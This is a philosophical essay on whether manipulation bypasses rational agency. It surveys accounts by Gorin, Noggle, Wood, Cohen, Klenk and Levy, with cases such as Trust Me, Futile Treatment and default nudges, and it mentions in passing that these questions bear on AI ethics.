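# Manipulation as bypassing rational agency: the philosophical account and its use in AI ethics

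## The claim that manipulation bypasses reason

Most philosophers distinguish manipulation from both giving people reasons and forcing them. On one common view, the bypass account, manipulation works by getting around or undermining a person's capacity to reason, whereas legitimate persuasion engages that capacity. The distinction matters in medicine, where ethicists widely hold that manipulation can invalidate a patient's consent, and in AI, where developers and regulators need some way to tell systems that persuade their users from systems that manipulate them.

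### Four kinds of influence

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) describes two people deciding where to have dinner. Hansel wants Chinese food and Gretel wants Lebanese. They have agreed to take turns choosing, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel could still try to persuade her with reasons, such as that the Chinese restaurant is closer and they both have to be up early. He could also sulk. Gretel already knows what he prefers, so the sulking gives her no new fact to weigh. Hansel would be playing on her sympathy to make her give his preference more weight than it deserves on her turn.

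Giving reasons of that sort is rational persuasion, which means influencing someone with relevant facts, sound reasons and evidence that they can assess. Sulking is manipulation, both in Noggle's judgment and in ordinary speech. If Hansel falsely told Gretel that the Lebanese restaurant had shut down, he would be using deception, which works by causing a false belief. If he had the only car and threatened to leave her by the roadside at night unless she agreed, he would be using coercion. According to *Manipulation*, Harrison's (2015) review of the essay collection of the same name, the philosopher Allen Wood holds that coercion either takes away a person's choice entirely or leaves her no acceptable alternative.

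Manipulation is not sharply separated from deception or coercion. Noggle counts lying as one form of manipulation but argues that manipulation doesn't require it, since sulking deceives nobody. He points out that if all manipulation were deception, the wrongness of deceiving would fully explain why manipulation is wrong. Wood puts manipulation on a continuum with coercion. As Jongepier and Klenk (2022) explain in *Online manipulation*, manipulation is the milder of the two and steers a choice without quite removing it. An evening of sulking is unpleasant for Gretel, and enough such evenings might come close to a threat.

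### What manipulation is, and what is wrong with it

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) distinguishes two questions that a theory of manipulation should answer. The identification question is which influences are manipulative, and the evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong. Defining manipulation as wrongful influence, in the way that murder is wrongful homicide, might seem to answer both at once.

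Wood argues against this in his chapter "Coercion, Manipulation, Exploitation" (2014). He thinks moral argument should point to facts about a situation that give us reasons to condemn or approve it, and a word that already contains the condemnation cannot supply those reasons. As Jongepier and Klenk note, saying that social media is wrong because it is manipulative explains something only if "manipulative" describes more than badness. Wood also gives an example of manipulation that many people would applaud, in which a politician silences a heckler at a rally by handling him skillfully instead of having security guards remove him.

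Even if the word "manipulation" is defined neutrally, manipulation may still be pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong to some extent, though other considerations can outweigh this. On this view, an interrogator acts rightly on balance if she manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, but she still has a moral reason to get the answer by other means if she can.

### The account

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, gives the bypass account its sharpest statement, and does so in order to refute it. He begins with the rational capacities, by which he means the abilities

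- to assess and revise one's beliefs according to basic logic;
- to judge one's options by standards that come from one's own beliefs, values and preferences;
- to adjust those beliefs, values and preferences in light of new information;
- to act on one's judgment of what there is most reason to do.

According to what Gorin calls the Bypass or Subvert View, manipulation "necessarily either bypasses or subverts" the rational capacities of the person whose behavior it influences.

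Influence bypasses a person's rational capacities when it doesn't engage them at all, and subverts them when it engages them but keeps them from functioning. Gorin borrows an example of subversion from the philosopher Eric Cave. Two people are on their way to a play, and the one who never wanted to go triggers the other's compulsive need to check the stove, so that she turns back. She had decided to see the play, and the compulsion stops her from acting on that judgment. The word "necessarily" makes the view a claim about all manipulation, so a single clear case of manipulation that left the capacities working would refute it.

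Wood's wording is close to Gorin's formula but weaker. Manipulative behavior, he writes, affects what people choose by means that "circumvent or subvert" their rational thinking about the decision. It also disrupts ways of choosing that people "would critically endorse" if they thought about the matter clearly and made no mistakes. He presents this as "characteristic" of manipulation, which is a weaker claim than a full definition or a condition that every instance must meet. Some of the manipulation he discusses elsewhere in the chapter looks more like pressure than like interference with reasoning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. Harrison points out that manipulation in Wood's sense does not require a manipulator, since circumstances alone can make a person's alternatives less attractive.

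Gorin calls the view dominant and lists its supporters in a note: Marcia Baron, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Hadley Burroughs, Cave, Patricia Greenspan, Claudia Mills, and Lawrence Stern. He adds T. M. Scanlon by inference. But Gorin says only that these philosophers advanced the view "in one form or another", and the survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies several of them differently. Cave does not claim that all manipulation is of the kind he describes. Baron traces the fault to a vice in the manipulator, and Greenspan treats manipulation as a hybrid of coercion and deception. Mills's manipulator passes off bad reasons as good ones, which is closer to trickery. These writers do seem to agree that manipulation is hostile to reason, but probably fewer of them than Gorin lists are committed to the stronger claim that it bypasses or subverts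 reason in every case and by definition.

### The argument for it

Part of the account's appeal, Gorin thinks, is simply that it fits a broad range of cases. The rest comes from an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Rational persuasion is morally unobjectionable, even exemplary, because it engages the other person's rational capacities.
2. Manipulation is wrong, at least pro tanto, so it is the contrary of rational persuasion and never a form of it.
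3. To bypass or subvert someone's rational capacities is morally objectionable.
4. So manipulation always consists in bypassing or subverting those capacities, and that is what makes it wrong.

Premise 1 draws on Kant's view that people differ from things, which one may simply use, because people can set ends for themselves and act for reasons. Offering Gretel a reason treats the decision as hers, because she can examine the reason, find it weak and say no, whereas someone who works on her sympathy is looking for whatever will make her give way. Mills describes the manipulator as interested in reasons only as "causal levers", so that a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it moves the target. The Kant scholar Thomas Hill finds in Kant's duty of respect the idea that one should reason with others rather than work on them by nonrational techniques. The legal scholar Sunstein (2015) makes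 a similar complaint in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, arguing that manipulation can make people instruments of another's will and that it fails to treat them with respect.

The argument is not deductively valid. Even if all rational persuasion engages reason and no manipulation is rational persuasion, it does not follow that manipulation fails to engage reason. Similarly, all dogs are mammals and no cat is a dog, but cats are still mammals. Hansel's threat to leave Gretel by the roadside is coercion rather than rational persuasion, yet it works only because she understands it and reasons correctly about what to do. Defining rational persuasion as any engagement of someone's rational capacities would make the argument valid, but the threat would then count as rational persuasion.

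Premise 2 also needs more support than it usually gets. Anyone who follows Wood in keeping wrongness out of the definition has to argue that manipulation is always wrong to some extent, which Gorin denies. Respect for rational agency can also lead to a different account of manipulation. Massimo Renzo, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, starts from the same Kantian prohibition on using people as mere means, but argues that the manipulator needs the target's practical reasoning to keep working so that he can use it for his own ends. If Renzo is right, manipulation can disrespect a person's rational agency by exploiting it.

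The argument is more fairly read as a proposal about what best explains the cases. On this account, all manipulative acts bypass reason, and this shared property would explain both how manipulation differs from honest argument and why it is wrong. Whether every manipulative act has this property depends on what "bypass" means.

### What "bypass" could mean

Taken literally, bypassing reason means producing behavior without any input from it. The stock example is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a hidden message to drink Coke affects what the viewer does without any deliberation. Real subliminal advertising almost certainly has nothing like this power. Gorin takes two stranger cases from the literature on free will. Harry Frankfurt imagined a man named Black who can control the processes in Jones's brain and so determine what Jones chooses, though in Frankfurt's story Jones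 does what Black wants unprompted and Black never has to intervene. In Alfred Mele's case, a dean who wants an academic named Beth to work harder hires psychologists to brainwash her. They instill the attitudes of a productive scholar and erase the values that had held her back. Noggle repeats an anecdote closer to ordinary life about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he stepped toward the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. Conditioning of this kind can create a desire without changing any belief about what there is reason to do.

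These are clear cases of bypassing, but they may not all be clear cases of manipulation. Christian Coons and Michael Weber, who edited the volume that contains Wood's chapter, suspect that the free-will cases are closer to assault or invasion, though Harrison sees no good reason to exclude them. Nothing Hansel does resembles these cases. Gretel can notice the sulk, think about it, and decide that getting her way is not worth a miserable dinner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens with ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, nagging and emotional blackmail, and concedes that none of them completely bypasses deliberation.

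On a more charitable reading, manipulation bypasses conscious awareness. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Examples include misdirection, gaslighting (making someone doubt her own judgment) and framing effects. Some evidence suggests that patients more readily choose an operation described as having a 90 percent survival rate than one described as having a 10 percent fatality rate, though the two are the same. The definition explains well why manipulation would threaten self-government, since nobody can critically examine an influence she has not noticed. However, it shifts the topic from rationality to awareness, and Susser and his colleagues allow that a manipulated person may decide rationally.

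The view that manipulation must be hidden also has trouble with Hansel, whose sulking works only if Gretel notices it. Some defenders say that only the intention behind the influence must be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither. Jongepier and Klenk consider another defense, which is to reclassify open pressure as coercion. This fits Wood's continuum, but it implies that everyone who complains of an obviously manipulative guilt trip is using the wrong word.

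Joseph Raz's description of manipulation supports a broader reading. Manipulation, he wrote, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". On this reading, the target does deliberate, but a non-rational influence enters the deliberation and helps determine the outcome. Hansel's sulk now qualifies, but so do a graphic warning that tells a smoker nothing new and an appeal to imagine being on the receiving end of one's own action. The reading also covers a candidate who dresses up for a job interview, which gives the interviewer little evidence of what she is like on an ordinary day, yet hardly anyone would call her a manipulator. Some non-rational influences may even help people reason. A nudge changes how a choice is presented in a way that predictably shifts what people choose, without removing options or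 altering incentives much, and Neil Levy argues in *Nudges in a post-truth world* (2017) that certain nudges make people more responsive to evidence.

Sunstein addresses this breadth by treating manipulation as a matter of degree. He proposes that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He admits that "sufficiently" leaves the boundary open and thinks that it should. This is sensible for a lawyer who has to distinguish credit card offers from campaign advertisements, but as an account of what manipulation is, it leaves the hard question of what counts as sufficient unanswered.

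Blumenthal-Barby, a bioethicist, prefers to drop the word "manipulation" and use "nonargumentative influence" for whatever falls between rational persuasion and coercion. She divides such influence into reason-bypassing and reason-countering kinds. What Skinner's students did would be reason-bypassing, while the trick with the stove is better described as reason-countering, since it defeats a judgment that the theatergoer has already made. The split corresponds roughly to Gorin's two verbs. Because Blumenthal-Barby is not defining manipulation, a harmless influence of either kind is not a counterexample to her account.

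Anyone who wants a definition faces a dilemma. Read strictly, the bypass account covers brain control and imaginary advertisements but misses the sulking, nagging and guilt trips that people complain about every day, while a loose reading counts wearing a suit to an interview and putting warnings on cigarettes as manipulation. Widening "reason" to include some emotional appeals does not help by itself, because someone must then say which ones count as rational, and that is close to the question the account was meant to answer. The most promising middle option is the second half of Gorin's formula, "subvert", which requires only that something impede the target's reasoning. Gorin argues that this fails too, because a manipulator can get what he wants with perfectly good arguments.

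## Manipulation that works through the target's reasoning

Gorin considers four readings of "bypass or subvert", each looser than the last. He rejects each by describing a manipulator who succeeds without doing what that reading says manipulators must do. A reader who sees no manipulation in these cases has no reason to give up the bypassing account.

### Four readings and the cases against them

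The strictest reading is complete bypass, where the target's reason plays no part in producing the behavior. Gorin challenges this reading with a case called Election. A presidential candidate named Jones needs the votes of religious conservatives, so he quotes Scripture whenever he defends his platform, though he privately doubts that God exists. If the quotations win him votes, he has plausibly manipulated the voters, but he could do it only because they reasoned. They took his apparent faith as a reason to support him and acted on it, and Jones relied on them to make that inference.

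Election is not a counterexample to the claim that manipulation subverts rational capacities, since voters who knew what Jones believed would probably have chosen differently. Gorin therefore considers subversion as active interference, in which the manipulator induces a mental state that keeps those capacities from working properly. The trick with the stove, which he calls Theater, fits this reading well. So does Legislation, in which officials frighten the public through a compliant press and then present a bill as a security measure when it will entrench their own power. Frightened citizens give too much weight to anything that promises safety.

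Some manipulators, though, exploit a flaw that is already present in the target's reasoning. In Futile Treatment, a ninety-year-old patient, Ms. Jackson, demands an expensive and scarce treatment for an ailment that will not kill her. Her doctor gives her at most six months to live and has already decided not to provide it. To avoid hurting her, he tells her truthfully that 10 percent of patients who have the treatment do not survive, rather than that 90 percent do. She decides that the risk is too great and "refuses" a treatment that nobody was going to give her. The doctor exploits a bias she already had, without making her unable to deliberate.

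Gorin's third reading drops the requirement that the manipulator cause the fault. To subvert someone's capacities is now to influence her through a process that keeps them from doing their job, and their job is to help her achieve her own ends, given what she already believes and values. Ms. Jackson wants every chance of better health, so a choice that depends on wording works against her own purposes. (Anyone who regards the doctor's choice of words as implicit advice may find her response less irrational than Gorin does.)

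Gorin offers two cases against this reading. In one, a doctor uses framing to help a severely depressed patient reach the decision that fits the patient's own considered judgment, which depression keeps the patient from reaching through reasoning. Gorin calls this manipulation but thinks it is not even pro tanto wrong, and some readers will hesitate to call it manipulation. In the other case, Lucrative Suicide, the target's reasoning is unimpaired. Jacques has concluded after long reflection that life without God would be meaningless and not worth living, but he believes in God and so wants to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, collects the most powerful arguments for atheism and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself, having reasoned well at every step given his beliefs and values.

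One might object that Jacques had no good reason to die, whatever he believed. The fourth reading allows for this because it gives the rational capacities the wider function of guiding people toward what the actual reasons support, whether or not they have noticed those reasons. Mills's view is similar, since her manipulator presents bad reasons as good ones. James did not quite do that, because he never told Jacques that God's nonexistence was a reason to die and instead relied on Jacques already thinking so. Gorin extends Mills's view to manipulators who exploit an existing mistake, and on the extended view James does subvert Jacques's reason.

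Gorin then uses Mills's own remark about "causal levers" to argue against this reading. If good and bad reasons can work equally well, a manipulator who is indifferent to the quality of reasons will use good ones whenever they are more effective.

The Trust Me case is the purest example. Someone plans to tell you a lie in two months, but it is so outrageous that you might not believe it, so he spends the two months earning your trust. He gives you sensible advice, convinces you of various things with sound arguments, makes true claims that you can easily check, and criticizes other people when they lie. Just before the two months are up, he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie. Gorin thinks that if you found the plan in the man's journal a year later, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you the whole time.

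None of the four readings explains why. He did not bypass your reason, because everything he did appealed to it. He didn't trigger compulsion or panic, or exploit a bias. His advice served your ends, and your capacities led you to the conclusion that the real reasons supported. It matters that he never tells the lie, because otherwise a defender of the account could say that the lie itself was the subversion and the two months were only preparation.

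In Gorin's Global Warming case, Candidate Green runs for president solely to cut greenhouse gas emissions, but she knows she cannot win on that issue. She has polling experts find out what voters care about, adopts the popular position on everything except emissions, argues for those positions persuasively and wins. She then pursues emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the correct ones, so people had good reason to vote for her platform. He concludes from the two cases that one person can manipulate another using only good reasons and sound arguments.

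### Three replies

A defender can deny that these are cases of manipulation. This is most plausible for Green. Gorin says that she did not make emissions central to her campaign, but does not say how much voters knew about her plans. If she stated them openly and talked mostly about other things, she did what candidates ordinarily do. If she concealed them, her voters lacked a fact they needed, and a defender can say that this impeded their reasoning. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes a politician who cares nothing about the environment but wins office by giving voters good arguments for protecting it, and he counts this as manipulation. But if she then protects the environment, it is not obvious what her voters have to complain about.

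An ulterior motive is not enough to make an influence manipulative. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, compares two conversations in which David tells Dina about a party, hoping that she will bring a friend he is interested in. In the first, Dina asks David whether she should go, and he truthfully tells her that she would meet people who could help her career. In the second, David seeks Dina out and tells her the same thing, knowing that she is attracted to him and will probably read more into it. David gives the same good reason and has the same private hope both times, but Cohen finds manipulation only in the second conversation.

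Trust Me is harder to dismiss, because the speaker was preparing you to believe a lie. Even so, Gorin probably claims too much when he says that the good choices you made on the speaker's advice were also products of manipulation. The speaker manipulated your trust, but if he told you, correctly, that your train left at six, it would be odd to say that he manipulated you into catching it.

A second reply is that Trust Me is a case of deception about motives, since the man criticizes liars while planning a lie and so gains your trust through a false belief about himself. Gorin answers that you had no reason to withhold your trust, because the lie never came. This answer seems weak, because a person who intends to deceive you is not trustworthy, even if he has to leave the country before he gets the chance. You therefore had a reason to distrust him, which your capacities failed to detect.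 The second reply thus defends the fourth reading against Trust Me.

However, it does not cover every case. Cohen points out that people who keep their intentions to themselves often deceive nobody, because no general norm requires them to disclose all their intentions. Sometimes the target also knows the motive. In one of Cohen's examples, a beggar watches a family until they enter a shop that sells expensive chocolates, and then asks the father for money. The father often gives to charity and wants to set an example for his children, who are with him, though he would not have stopped for the same beggar in the street a minute earlier. He gives, acting on his own values. He may not realize how carefully the beggar chose the moment, but that has little bearing on whether he should give. Cohen calls this manipulation. Someone could object that it is good timing instead, but not on the grounds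 that the beggar deceived the father about what he wanted.

The third reply is that withholding information subverts reason even when everything the speaker says is true. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, gives the materials for it. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that would make Bob wary of her position. She thinks he would be wrong to draw that conclusion, so she deliberately leaves them out. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and defines it by five conditions:

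1. The persuader aims to convince someone of a thesis.
2. She believes that the thesis is true and rationally justifiable.
3. She knows of something true that he might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves it out, because she fears that it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to do this.

The last condition excludes salespeople and other open advocates, as well as quarrels in which each side is clearly trying to win. Anna also isn't rationally manipulating Bob if she simply runs out of time, or if she skips a fact she knows he already has.

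Breakey argues that Anna wrongs Bob as a thinker. She expects him to reason badly from the facts, so she does that part of the reasoning for him without his knowledge. Even if he ends up with a true belief, he holds it insecurely, because he has no answer ready when he comes across what she left out. The weakness in his thinking that worried her also goes uncorrected. He has not agreed to any of this, and her strategy would be unlikely to work if she told him about it.

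This plausibly explains how sound arguments could impede someone's reasoning. It fits Green if she hid her priorities, although Breakey says people expect politicians to argue only one side, which may excuse her. It fits Trust Me less well, because the missing fact there concerns whether to trust the speaker, not whether his arguments are sound.

The reply also uses "subvert" very broadly. Suppose Anna had not known the facts about fetal development. Bob would have had the same evidence and reasoned from it to the same conclusion, but nobody would have manipulated him. A defender can say that manipulation also requires intention, as Gorin's opening description of the view does. But if merely lacking a relevant fact counts as subversion, then almost everyone's reasoning is subverted almost all the time, and only Anna's intention and Bob's expectations distinguish manipulation from ordinary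 ignorance. Anna does seem to manipulate Bob, but it is much less clear that she does so by affecting his rational capacities.

### Pressure in the open

Accounts based on deception or withheld information require the manipulator to hide something, but much everyday manipulation hides nothing. Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, like Hansel's sulk, are hard to miss. Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield, both discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are among those who answer that only the intention has to be hidden. This is plausible in some cases, since someone who knows that a friend is influencing her but is wrong about why may see no need to resist. Othello, for example, knows that Iago is advising him but not that Iago wants to destroy him. But the answer does not help with teenagers who openly pressure a friend to smoke. Whitfield requires only that manipulators be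 able to deny their intentions plausibly, but it is hard to see why nagging would stop being manipulative if the nagger had no plausible denial.

Open pressure is also hard for the other readings to explain, because a person who gives in to it may be reasoning well. The bioethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient does not take a drug. The patient is not convinced that it is the best course, but takes it for the sake of a better relationship with the doctor. That is a good reason, even though the doctor created it. The patient is also intimidated, and a defender could say that this interferes with the patient's reasoning. But a calmer patient might make the same choice for the same reason, and the doctor's displeasure would still look like manipulation.

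### What critics put in its place

Most of these critics still think manipulation has something to do with reasons. They disagree about whether the fault lies in how the target responds or in how the manipulator influences him.

Gorin's own account concentrates on the manipulator. Manipulation, he proposes, is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", whether or not it bypasses or subverts the target's capacities. According to Cohen, Gorin's full definition requires the influence to be deliberate and non-coercive, and to meet one of four further conditions. The manipulator

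- believes that the target lacks sufficient reason to do what he wants;
- believes that the target has sufficient reason, but is not motivated by it;
- is motivated by that reason, but leads the target to act for some other one;
- uses means that do not reliably track reasons, such as framing effects or background music.

Trust Me and Global Warming meet the second condition. Cohen's objection begins with Michael, who advises Rachel to enroll in a master's program because it is excellent advice. He plans to enroll too, but Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he hides his enthusiasm and speaks in a flat voice. Cohen thinks Michael is acting manipulatively, although he has no ulterior motive and is helping Rachel respond to a good reason. Gorin could perhaps count the flat voice under the fourth condition, but that condition also covers an encouraging pat on a colleague's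 shoulder, which nobody would call manipulation.

Renzo (2025) keeps more of the original idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with the target's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that the target either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Because the manipulator exploits the target's practical agency rather than shutting it down, Renzo can say that manipulation is hostile to reason without saying that it bypasses reason. The encyclopedia objects that "reasons" is ambiguous. Jacques responded flawlessly to the reasons he took himself to have, but perhaps disastrously to the reasons he actually had. Until Renzo specifies which kind he means, it is hard to tell whether James manipulated Jacques on his account.

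Klenk treats manipulation as a kind of negligence. An honest persuader chooses a method because it reveals reasons to the other person, and would choose another if it did not. A manipulator chooses whatever works, and if his method also reveals reasons, as the arguments in Trust Me do, that is not why he chose it. Klenk compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech made without concern for whether it is true. The account keeps the contrast with rational persuasion but drops any claim that manipulation damages the target's capacities. It easily covers open pressure and people who sulk or charm without a conscious plan, and it may help with AI systems that have no intentions. But lovers and bantering friends also seldom choose their words to reveal reasons. Klenk accepts that they are manipulating each other and adds that this may be harmless. That is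 consistent, but it makes manipulation far more common than most people suppose.

Noggle's 2025 book, *Manipulation*, returns to the idea that something goes wrong in the target's reasoning. He argues that trickery and pressure are both manipulative because they influence people by inducing a mistake. Trickery gets them to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state, while pressure gets them to choose akratically, that is, against their own better judgment. Cohen offers a counterexample in which a couple disagree about a family camping trip. While they are still discussing it, one parent calls out to ask the children who wants to go, and the children cheer. The other parent now correctly judges that going is better than disappointing them. This parent has made no mistake and has not acted akratically, but has every right to feel manipulated. Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia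 entry, acknowledges there that his claim about akrasia may not convince everyone.

Cohen takes the failure of so many definitions as a sign that no strict definition exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his 2025 book, manipulation is a cluster concept, whose instances resemble clear examples to varying degrees without sharing a single set of necessary and sufficient features. The metaphor of operating a person like a machine unites the cluster. It fits better the more an influence gets inside the target's head, exploits psychological vulnerabilities, lacks transparency or departs from what people would expect in the situation. Mills's causal levers remain in this account as a metaphor, and interference with reason can make an influence more manipulative but isn't essential to manipulation.

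The drawback is that the concept becomes very broad. According to Cohen, calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means to make a conversation go more smoothly is manipulation, and he denies that manipulation is even typically bad. The encyclopedia objects that people who call an influence manipulative are usually criticizing it.

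## Whether nudges and emotional appeals bypass reason

Some manipulators use sound arguments, which suggests that the bypass account covers too little. On its loosest reading, the account also covers too much, because putting pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets, asking someone to imagine being the victim, and wearing a suit to a job interview would all count as manipulation.

### Emotions that fit the facts

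An obvious repair to the bypassing account is to count some emotions as rational. Fear of lung cancer is a sensible response to a real danger, and it may lead a smoker to give proper weight to statistics he has known for years. A boy whose mother asks how he would feel if someone took his toys may consider something he had ignored. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Levy argues that emotions are part of good reasoning because they narrow the options a person has to think about. He cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's evidence that people with emotional deficits make bad decisions or get stuck on easy ones.

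Guilt trips work through emotion, but guilt is sometimes fitting. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle imagines that Irving makes Tonya feel guilty about what she plans to do. This looks like manipulation if her plan is harmless, but perhaps not if it is seriously immoral. Classifying what Irving does therefore requires knowing whether Tonya ought to feel guilty, and how much. The same psychological process could be at work in both cases, so describing that process is not enough to determine whether he manipulates her.

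Philosophers also disagree about which standard of fittingness applies. Mills, and Noggle in his early work, judge fittingness by what the influencer believes, while Jason Hanna judges it by the facts. Suppose a campaigner wrongly believes that vaccines cause autism and frightens parents with photographs of sick children. She may be manipulating them by Hanna's standard, but not if her own beliefs set the standard.

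The interview suit is different because, although interviewers know that everyone dresses up, it still shows that the candidate knows the convention and took the trouble to follow it. On this reading, she has given the interviewer a small reason. Levy argues similarly about nudges.

### The premise that critics and defenders of nudging share

Many people save less for retirement than they think they should. They save more when their employer raises the default contribution rate in its pension plan, because people tend to accept the default. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea of a nudge, call such policies "libertarian paternalism" because the policies steer people for their own good but leave every option open.

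Critics of nudges object that a default set for employees bypasses their reasoning and so threatens their autonomy. Defenders mostly agree that it does, but they call this unavoidable because a form must have some default and a cafeteria must put something at eye level. The designer, they argue, may as well choose what helps people. Noggle replies that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into one another, but that does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

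Psychologists often distinguish fast, effortless and mostly unconscious mental processes from slow, effortful and conscious ones, and both sides of this dispute assume that only the slow ones are reasoning. The fast ones seem unintelligent partly because they are inflexible. For example, people still see a face in a pattern after they know that nobody is there. Fast processes can also be out of date. Consuming everything at once made sense when food spoiled quickly and the next meal was uncertain, but the same tendency now leaves people short of money in old age.

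### Levy's argument that nudges give reasons

In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), Levy rejects the shared premise. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A reason is a consideration for or against an action or a belief.
2. A reasoning mechanism is one whose proper function is to respond appropriately to reasons, by changing a person's inclinations or confidence as much as the reasons warrant.
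3. Defaults, frames and positions on a list work as implicit recommendations. People highlight the options they think are good, and others take the hint.
4. Recommendations are evidence about what to do.
5. So most nudges present reasons to mechanisms whose function is to respond to reasons, and they do not bypass reasoning.

A mechanism's proper function is what it is for, even if it fails to do it. The definition doesn't require the mechanism to be slow or conscious. Levy cites studies in which expert handball players chose worse moves when they had longer to think, and in which people who analyzed their reasons for liking various jams agreed less with expert tasters. He also denies that only fast processes are inflexible. Most people cannot refute a skilled climate change denier, whose argument may still seem strong to someone who knows its conclusion is false. Slow reasoning also does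 badly when given the wrong inputs, as fake news shows.

Levy also rejects the philosopher John Doris's test, which says that something defeats a person's agency if it causes her behavior and she would not recognize it as a reason if she learned of it. Levy replies that people understand too little about how their own minds work for their reactions to settle what counts as reasoning. A similar but less serious worry applies to Wood, who appeals to the ways of choosing that people would endorse on reflection but imagines them reflecting without error.

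The argument depends mostly on the third step. That step implies that a surgeon who quotes the survival rate is recommending the operation, and that Ms. Jackson in Gorin's Futile Treatment case was taking her doctor's advice. Some direct evidence supports it. The psychologist Craig McKenzie and his colleagues found that when an option was the default, people were more likely to say they had chosen it because the experimenters wanted them to.

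### Two examples with numbers

Ballot order is a hard case for Levy, because a candidate's place on the ballot usually reflects the alphabet or a random draw. Australians must vote and must number every candidate, and some simply number them from top to bottom. Levy cites an estimate that this "donkey vote" makes up 0.7 percent of votes. In a contest with 100,000 voters, that would be 700 ballots, all of which would go to whichever of the final two candidates in the count is listed higher. Swapping their places would change the margin between them by 1,400 votes.

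Levy grants that being first on the ballot is no reason to vote for a candidate. He thinks voters probably treat the top place as a recommendation, which would often be sensible elsewhere. On his view, a reasoning mechanism misfires. He notes that ballot order matters most to voters who know little about the candidates and so have most use for advice. But the same pattern would appear if voters who do not care simply did what was easiest. Levy allows that some "donkey voters", who number the candidates in the order listed, do so because it is easy or to protest against compulsory voting.

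Parmer (2022), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, is sympathetic to Levy but questions the idea of misfiring. A tobacco advertisement can draw attention to the fact that some attractive people smoke, which is not a good reason to buy cigarettes. Levy can say that the mechanism misfired, but Parmer wants an independent account of how such mechanisms normally work before accepting this. Without one, Levy could describe any bad influence on a fast process as a misfire, and nothing would count as bypassing.

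Levy's other example is a survey of lung specialists. By his figures, 54 percent of those who read about a hypothetical patient ordered a CT scan (the study's abstract says 53 percent). Another group read that the scan had already been ordered but not yet performed, and only 29 percent canceled it. If 54 percent of specialists think the patient needs a scan, one would expect about 46 percent to cancel. In *Omission bias and decision making in pulmonary and critical care medicine*, Aberegg, Haponik and Terry (2005) attributed the gap to a bias toward inaction and the status quo, and called continuing the evaluation the "suboptimal" choice.

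Levy thinks the specialists may have been rational. Another qualified doctor had thought the scan worthwhile, and an undecided specialist could reasonably take that into account. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about what the rest of one's evidence supports. Levy acknowledges that they disagree about how much weight it deserves.

Another question in the survey partly tests whether the doctors were deferring to a colleague's judgment. The question, reported earlier in Aberegg and Terry's *Omission Bias Influences the Medical Decisions of Pulmonary Specialists* (2004), described research suggesting that a routine treatment was harmful. Some doctors read that the treatment was already under way and others that it was not, but both groups had to choose between acting and doing nothing. Whether treatment had begun made no significant difference, with 50 percent using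 it in one version and 55 percent in the other. Aberegg and Terry concluded that the status quo effect disappears once one controls for the difference between acting and not acting. If the doctors had been deferring to a colleague, they should have been more likely to use the treatment when it was already under way.

The survey does not rule out Levy's view. News that a treatment does harm could easily outweigh a colleague's earlier decision to start it, and with only 122 respondents, it could have missed a modest effect. A better test would keep the effort of canceling constant and vary who ordered the scan. If Levy is right, specialists should cancel a student's order more often than an experienced colleague's.

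Experiments on defaults come closer to such a test, and the results are mixed. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025) found that people's willingness to accept a default depended on how far their interests matched those of whoever set it, which is how sensible people treat advice. But participants followed defaults more often than they accepted equally informative advice, so the information in a default cannot fully explain its effect. *Default as advice?* reports a Dutch experiment with 1,076 respondents, in which preselecting an option in a hypothetical pension choice shifted choices by 19 to 28 percentage points. When the researchers removed the implicit advice, preselection still shifted choices by 11 to 22 points.

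*Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, published in Behavioral Scientist, argues that defaults also work because accepting them takes less effort and because people dislike giving up what already feels like theirs. Saving effort can be a good reason to accept a default when little is at stake, but a pension is not a trivial matter. A related finding is that biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) influence people more when they are tired or distracted. Levy answers that someone who temporarily cannot think a question through should rely more on advice, but that does not explain why a default should have more influence than the same advice in words. Levy is probably right about part of the default effect, but the evidence does not support extending his account to all of it.

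### Bad defaults and bad reasons

Levy allows that some nudges may bypass reasoning. Priming, in which exposure to a word or an image affects later behavior, may give people evidence or may only bias how they process information, and he finds it hard to tell which. He also accepts that a nudge can undermine autonomy without bypassing reasoning. An airline that pre-ticks the box for overpriced travel insurance uses the same kind of mechanism as the employer with the pension plan, but its implicit advice is bad. Levy compares such nudges to lies, which don't bypass the hearer's reasoning but give the hearer false information to reason from.

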